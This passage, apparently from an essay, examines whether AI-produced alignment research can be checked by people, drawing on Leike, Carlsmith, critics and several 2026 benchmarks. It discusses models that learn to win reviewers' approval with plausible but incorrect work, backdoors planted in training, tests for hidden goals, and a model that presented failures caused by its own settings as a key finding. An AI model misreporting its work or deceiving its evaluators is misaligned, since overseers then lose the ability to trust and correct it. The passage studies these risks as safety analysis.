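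*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a way to use this authority sparingly. A person resolves the cases that the written rules don't settle, and a model learns from the record of their decisions. The model may then refuse an agent's action, narrow it or ask for further approval, as the person would have done, but only the person may approve. The model can therefore block something harmless by mistake, but it can't approve something harmful on its own. Anyone using this arrangement has to watch how many requests reach the person. If there are too many to read, the person will start approving them unread, and the last step in the chain will no longer check anything.

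## Alignment research done by models: the disputed case

Several plans for making advanced AI safe would have models do most of the alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. People would then check the results. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a typical plan. Developers first build AI agents that can run safety experiments, and confirm that these agents have no hidden goals. The agents and human researchers then study the next generation of agents and estimate how likely it is to be free of hidden goals too. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the new generation, which helps to assess the one after it.

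A mistaken finding about how to make models safe could affect every later generation of models, including those that help check the research, whereas a bug that gets past a code reviewer damages one program. But people may not be able to do all the research themselves. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, worries that models will speed up the development of more capable models so much that human safety researchers, who are few and slow by comparison, can't keep up.

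### Leike's argument

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) explained why he thought people could check such research. He was defending OpenAI's plan at the time, which was to build a "minimal viable product" for alignment, a model just good enough to help people make faster progress than they could alone. People would spend their time evaluating the model's research instead of producing their own, and would discard anything they couldn't evaluate rigorously.

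This works only if evaluating research is easier than producing it. Leike thinks evaluation is easier in most areas of life, and he gives everyday examples as well as P and NP. Football fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and few people would watch a sport that only its best players could follow. Shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Companies spend far less time judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it. Leike argues that if those judgements were worthless, promotions and dismissals would be random, and companies that didn't evaluate their employees would outcompete those that did.

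These are good counterexamples to R2, but in each of them the evaluator can easily observe the results, such as a score on a scoreboard or a battery that runs down by noon. Leike himself mentions nutritional supplements, which are harder to evaluate. Buyers can't tell what is in a pill without expensive laboratory equipment, and the market is full of poor products.

His most direct evidence is about research. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write. Four three-hour reviews take 12 hours, about an eightieth as long. Yet in an experiment at the conference, separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. For papers rated highly enough for a featured presentation, they agreed on acceptance 94% of the time.

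The 77% is less impressive than it sounds, because committees reject most papers. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of them. Two committees that chose at random would still agree on

$$0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 62.5\%$$

of the papers. At 77% agreement, each committee would reject 46% of the papers that the other accepted. So 12 hours of reviewing does detect something, but it leaves a lot to luck.

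Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. If they share a taste for fashionable methods, they would both accept a fashionable paper whose conclusions were false. Leike is careful to claim only that evaluation is easier for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

He adds that if people couldn't evaluate alignment research, human researchers would be in trouble too. Someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find its own solution.

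Leike grants exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and writing a program that halts is easier than checking whether an arbitrary program halts. Two of his exceptions apply directly to alignment research. The first is work by an adversary. Someone who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would find nothing wrong with the training code.

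The second is code that nobody can safely run. Much of a reviewer's advantage comes from running the program and seeing what happens. If the program might break out of its test environment, the reviewer has to find the flaw by reading the code, and Leike thinks it could then be easier to rewrite the program from scratch. In that case the redundancy claim would be true, if the reviewer can write the program.

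### Proposals that only look good

Leike had proposed the minimal viable product earlier in 2022, and Christiano and several critics argued about it in the online comments. One critic answered the point about human research by saying that people who write alignment proposals make honest mistakes but rarely set out to write something that looks safe and isn't. Their readers therefore rely on the author's good faith, perhaps without noticing. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A manager might catch an employee's accidental bugs but miss deliberate ones, and still be right to accept the code because the employee is honest. Approval is much less reliable when a model has learned to win it, as generators did when trained against a fixed judge.

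Another critic thought Leike was worrying about the wrong problem. The critic cited the history of philosophy and cryptography as evidence that informal arguments with hidden flaws often convince people, and concluded that good proposals wouldn't struggle to do so.

Others made the point by counting. Imagine that 2^200 possible documents would look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and that 2^100 of them are correct. A model that produced a promising document at random would have a chance of about 1 in 10^30 of producing a correct one. More careful reviewing would help, but perhaps not enough. If five years of study by an expert cut the promising documents to 2^150, the chance would still be about 1 in 10^15. (All these numbers are invented.)

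Christiano replied that the argument applies equally to people. If it were sound, almost everything that people write to look like good alignment work would be persuasive and wrong, which he considered partly true at most. He also thought the argument missed what matters, because it doesn't account for how clever the author is. He preferred to imagine giving the work to human sociopaths. If the evaluation is short, fooling the evaluator is easier than doing good work. If it is long and includes well-informed critics who point out holes, he expected that good work would soon become easier, though this depends on the kind of work.

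Christiano's critic answered that human authors know how they reached their conclusions and can show others their reasoning. A model, the critic argued, may think so differently from people that it finds inventing a humanly plausible line of reasoning easier than following one. Christiano took the critic to be claiming that evaluation stays harder than generation until the evaluator is almost perfect, which he thought was plainly wrong. The critic agreed that this was the crux, but they did not resolve it.

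The counting argument is weak as it stands, because no generator picks at random from all the documents that would persuade a reviewer. It is better as a warning about training. Rewarding a model only for persuading reviewers doesn't favour correct documents over equally persuasive incorrect ones, so something other than the reviewers' approval has to steer the model towards the correct ones.

Leike conceded that people without AI assistance would probably accept some bad proposals. He said that rejecting good ones matters less, because a model can always write more. He hoped that people working with AI assistants would be better at evaluating proposals than at writing them.

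Christiano also defended the example of cryptography, where he thought recognising a good cipher is clearly easier than inventing one. A critic guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took about a tenth as much effort as learning which attacks a cipher has to withstand. Even now nobody can prove that AES is secure, and finding a secure cipher might be trivial once somebody knew how to recognise one.

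This is the best case for R2 in the exchange, because it suggests that learning to check can be most of the work. If alignment is similar, the plan gives that work to the models too. People would then have to judge whether the models had thought of the right attacks.

### Sorting research by its tests

Much of this disagreement comes from treating alignment research as one kind of work. Carlsmith classifies it by how it can be evaluated, regardless of the skills needed to produce it. He doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a great conceptual achievement, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

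| Kind of research | Example from alignment | How people check it |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a score | Making a model cheat less often on a set of tasks | Measure the score again |
| Experimental science | Finding out whether punishing bad intentions in a model's written reasoning removes them or hides them | Run further experiments |
| Mathematics | Proving a theorem about debate | Check the proof |
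| Conceptual research | Arguing that a set of tests would reveal a dangerous model | Think and argue about it |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the first three. He groups mathematics with the experimental sciences because the methods for checking both are strong. Experiments on models are also unusually convenient, since researchers can inspect, change and retest a model at computer speed. He worries most about conceptual research. People have made progress in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, but experts in those fields disagree for much longer than physicists or biologists do.

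For proofs, the objection fails for the same reason it did with Lean, and the remaining doubt is whether the statement being proved is the right one. That doubt can be large in alignment, because a correct theorem, such as the one about prover-estimator debate, may not settle what developers need to know.

### Research with a measurable result

Models already do well at some research that can be scored clearly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight machine-learning problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate model wrote and ran the code. A script scored the solutions on held-out data. At least two human experts per problem worked under the same conditions.

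The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40. The scoring script couldn't have designed any of these experiments, and a person can read its output without being able to design them. R2 is therefore false for this work, and the chain of checks can stop at the score on the held-back data.

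Jaffe and Sherburn, however, chose problems that were easy to verify, and scoring usually took less than ten minutes. On four of the problems, they also ran the models without giving them the scores or the scoring method. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few problems, the drop could be chance, and the experts, unlike the model, had been able to see their scores. Both models made their own tests to replace the missing one, but those made by the older Claude Opus 4.5 often predicted the real score poorly.

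None of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. Neither did the human experts' solutions, so the problems probably didn't require one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested for new ideas more directly by asking models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that method's improvement. Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise", but measuring the improvement makes such a claim easy to refute.

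Somebody still has to interpret an experiment. The strongest human experts in *TasteVal* first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a worse case from tests on Epoch AI's own work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study of other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

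The measurements in that study may all have been accurate, and rerunning it with the same settings would have given much the same result. Finding the mistake required someone to ask why the answers were missing. More generally, Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at tasks that needed judgement. In November, Hong found that even the two models that led Epoch's index of general capabilities fell short of its employee standard.

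### Judging research before there is a result

Choosing which research to do is harder to check, because nobody has the results yet. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score proposals for experiments. At first the researchers agreed only 53% of the time about which of two proposals was better. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their differences in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only strongly held judgements. Keeping only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores raised it to 77%.

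On the 92 pairs that remained, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Most of the others did little better than chance. The comparison may be unfair to both sides. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

But a higher score would still have been weak evidence of good judgement. Baig and colleagues had no record of which proposals led to good research, so they measured how often the model agreed with human researchers. A model that matched the researchers perfectly would share their mistakes, and one with better judgement would lose points wherever it correctly disagreed with them. Baig and colleagues also had to discard the cases where researchers disagreed with each other, which are probably where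 people most need help.

Political science shows a similar divide between designing a study and choosing its question. Hall and Myers (2026) report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

A good enough judge might predict an experiment's result without running it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on 1,173 experiments. The best models closed about half the gap between simply predicting that the next score will equal the last and the best accuracy that random variation allows. So on these problems, running the experiment still gives information that a model's judgement doesn't.

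### Is the next model safe?

The plan's most important product is the estimate that the next generation is safe, and much of the work behind it is conceptual. Developers can't put a new model in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. As Bowkis and colleagues explain, they have to measure something else, such as honesty in an evaluation, and then judge how much it reveals about the model's behaviour in use. Debate could divide that judgement into smaller ones, but some of those would also be hard. For instance, a judge might have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the new one.

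Developers must then combine the evidence, and research papers can share errors just as checkers can. If ten papers that conclude the new model is safe all rely on the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory could make all ten wrong. A reviewer could find no mistake in any paper's methods and still be far too confident that the model is safe.

Human researchers face these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect models' errors to be harder to catch. Training on human approval leaves the errors that people tend to miss. Models also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, a model might save a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model taking it. Models can also produce research faster than people can read it carefully.

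In most sciences, later results correct such mistakes. Physicists in the nineteenth century believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, an idea that physicists dropped after experiments and Einstein's theory went against it. In alignment, developers might discover the mistake only from a dangerous model they have already deployed, which is too late for the discovery to serve as the check.

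The regress claim therefore holds for this last judgement. Each further check is another opinion about the same indirect evidence, and no independent evidence arrives in time to show whether the opinions are right. The redundancy claim is only partly true. A critic can find a flaw in a safety argument without being able to write a sound one, but approving the argument requires thinking of the dangers it leaves out, which is a large part of the original work.

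Carlsmith proposes using the research that people can check to improve their judgement of the rest. Researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure whether help from AI lets people find the ones they had missed. They could train a model only on text from before a certain date and compare its forecasts with what happened afterwards. Models could run a huge number of such experiments. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this work could produce trustworthy automated researchers without any major conceptual advance, though he accepts that the argument for trusting them would be partly conceptual. The experiments all depend on questions whose answers somebody already knows. Developers would still have to decide whether a method that works on those questions also works for judging whether a new model is safe.
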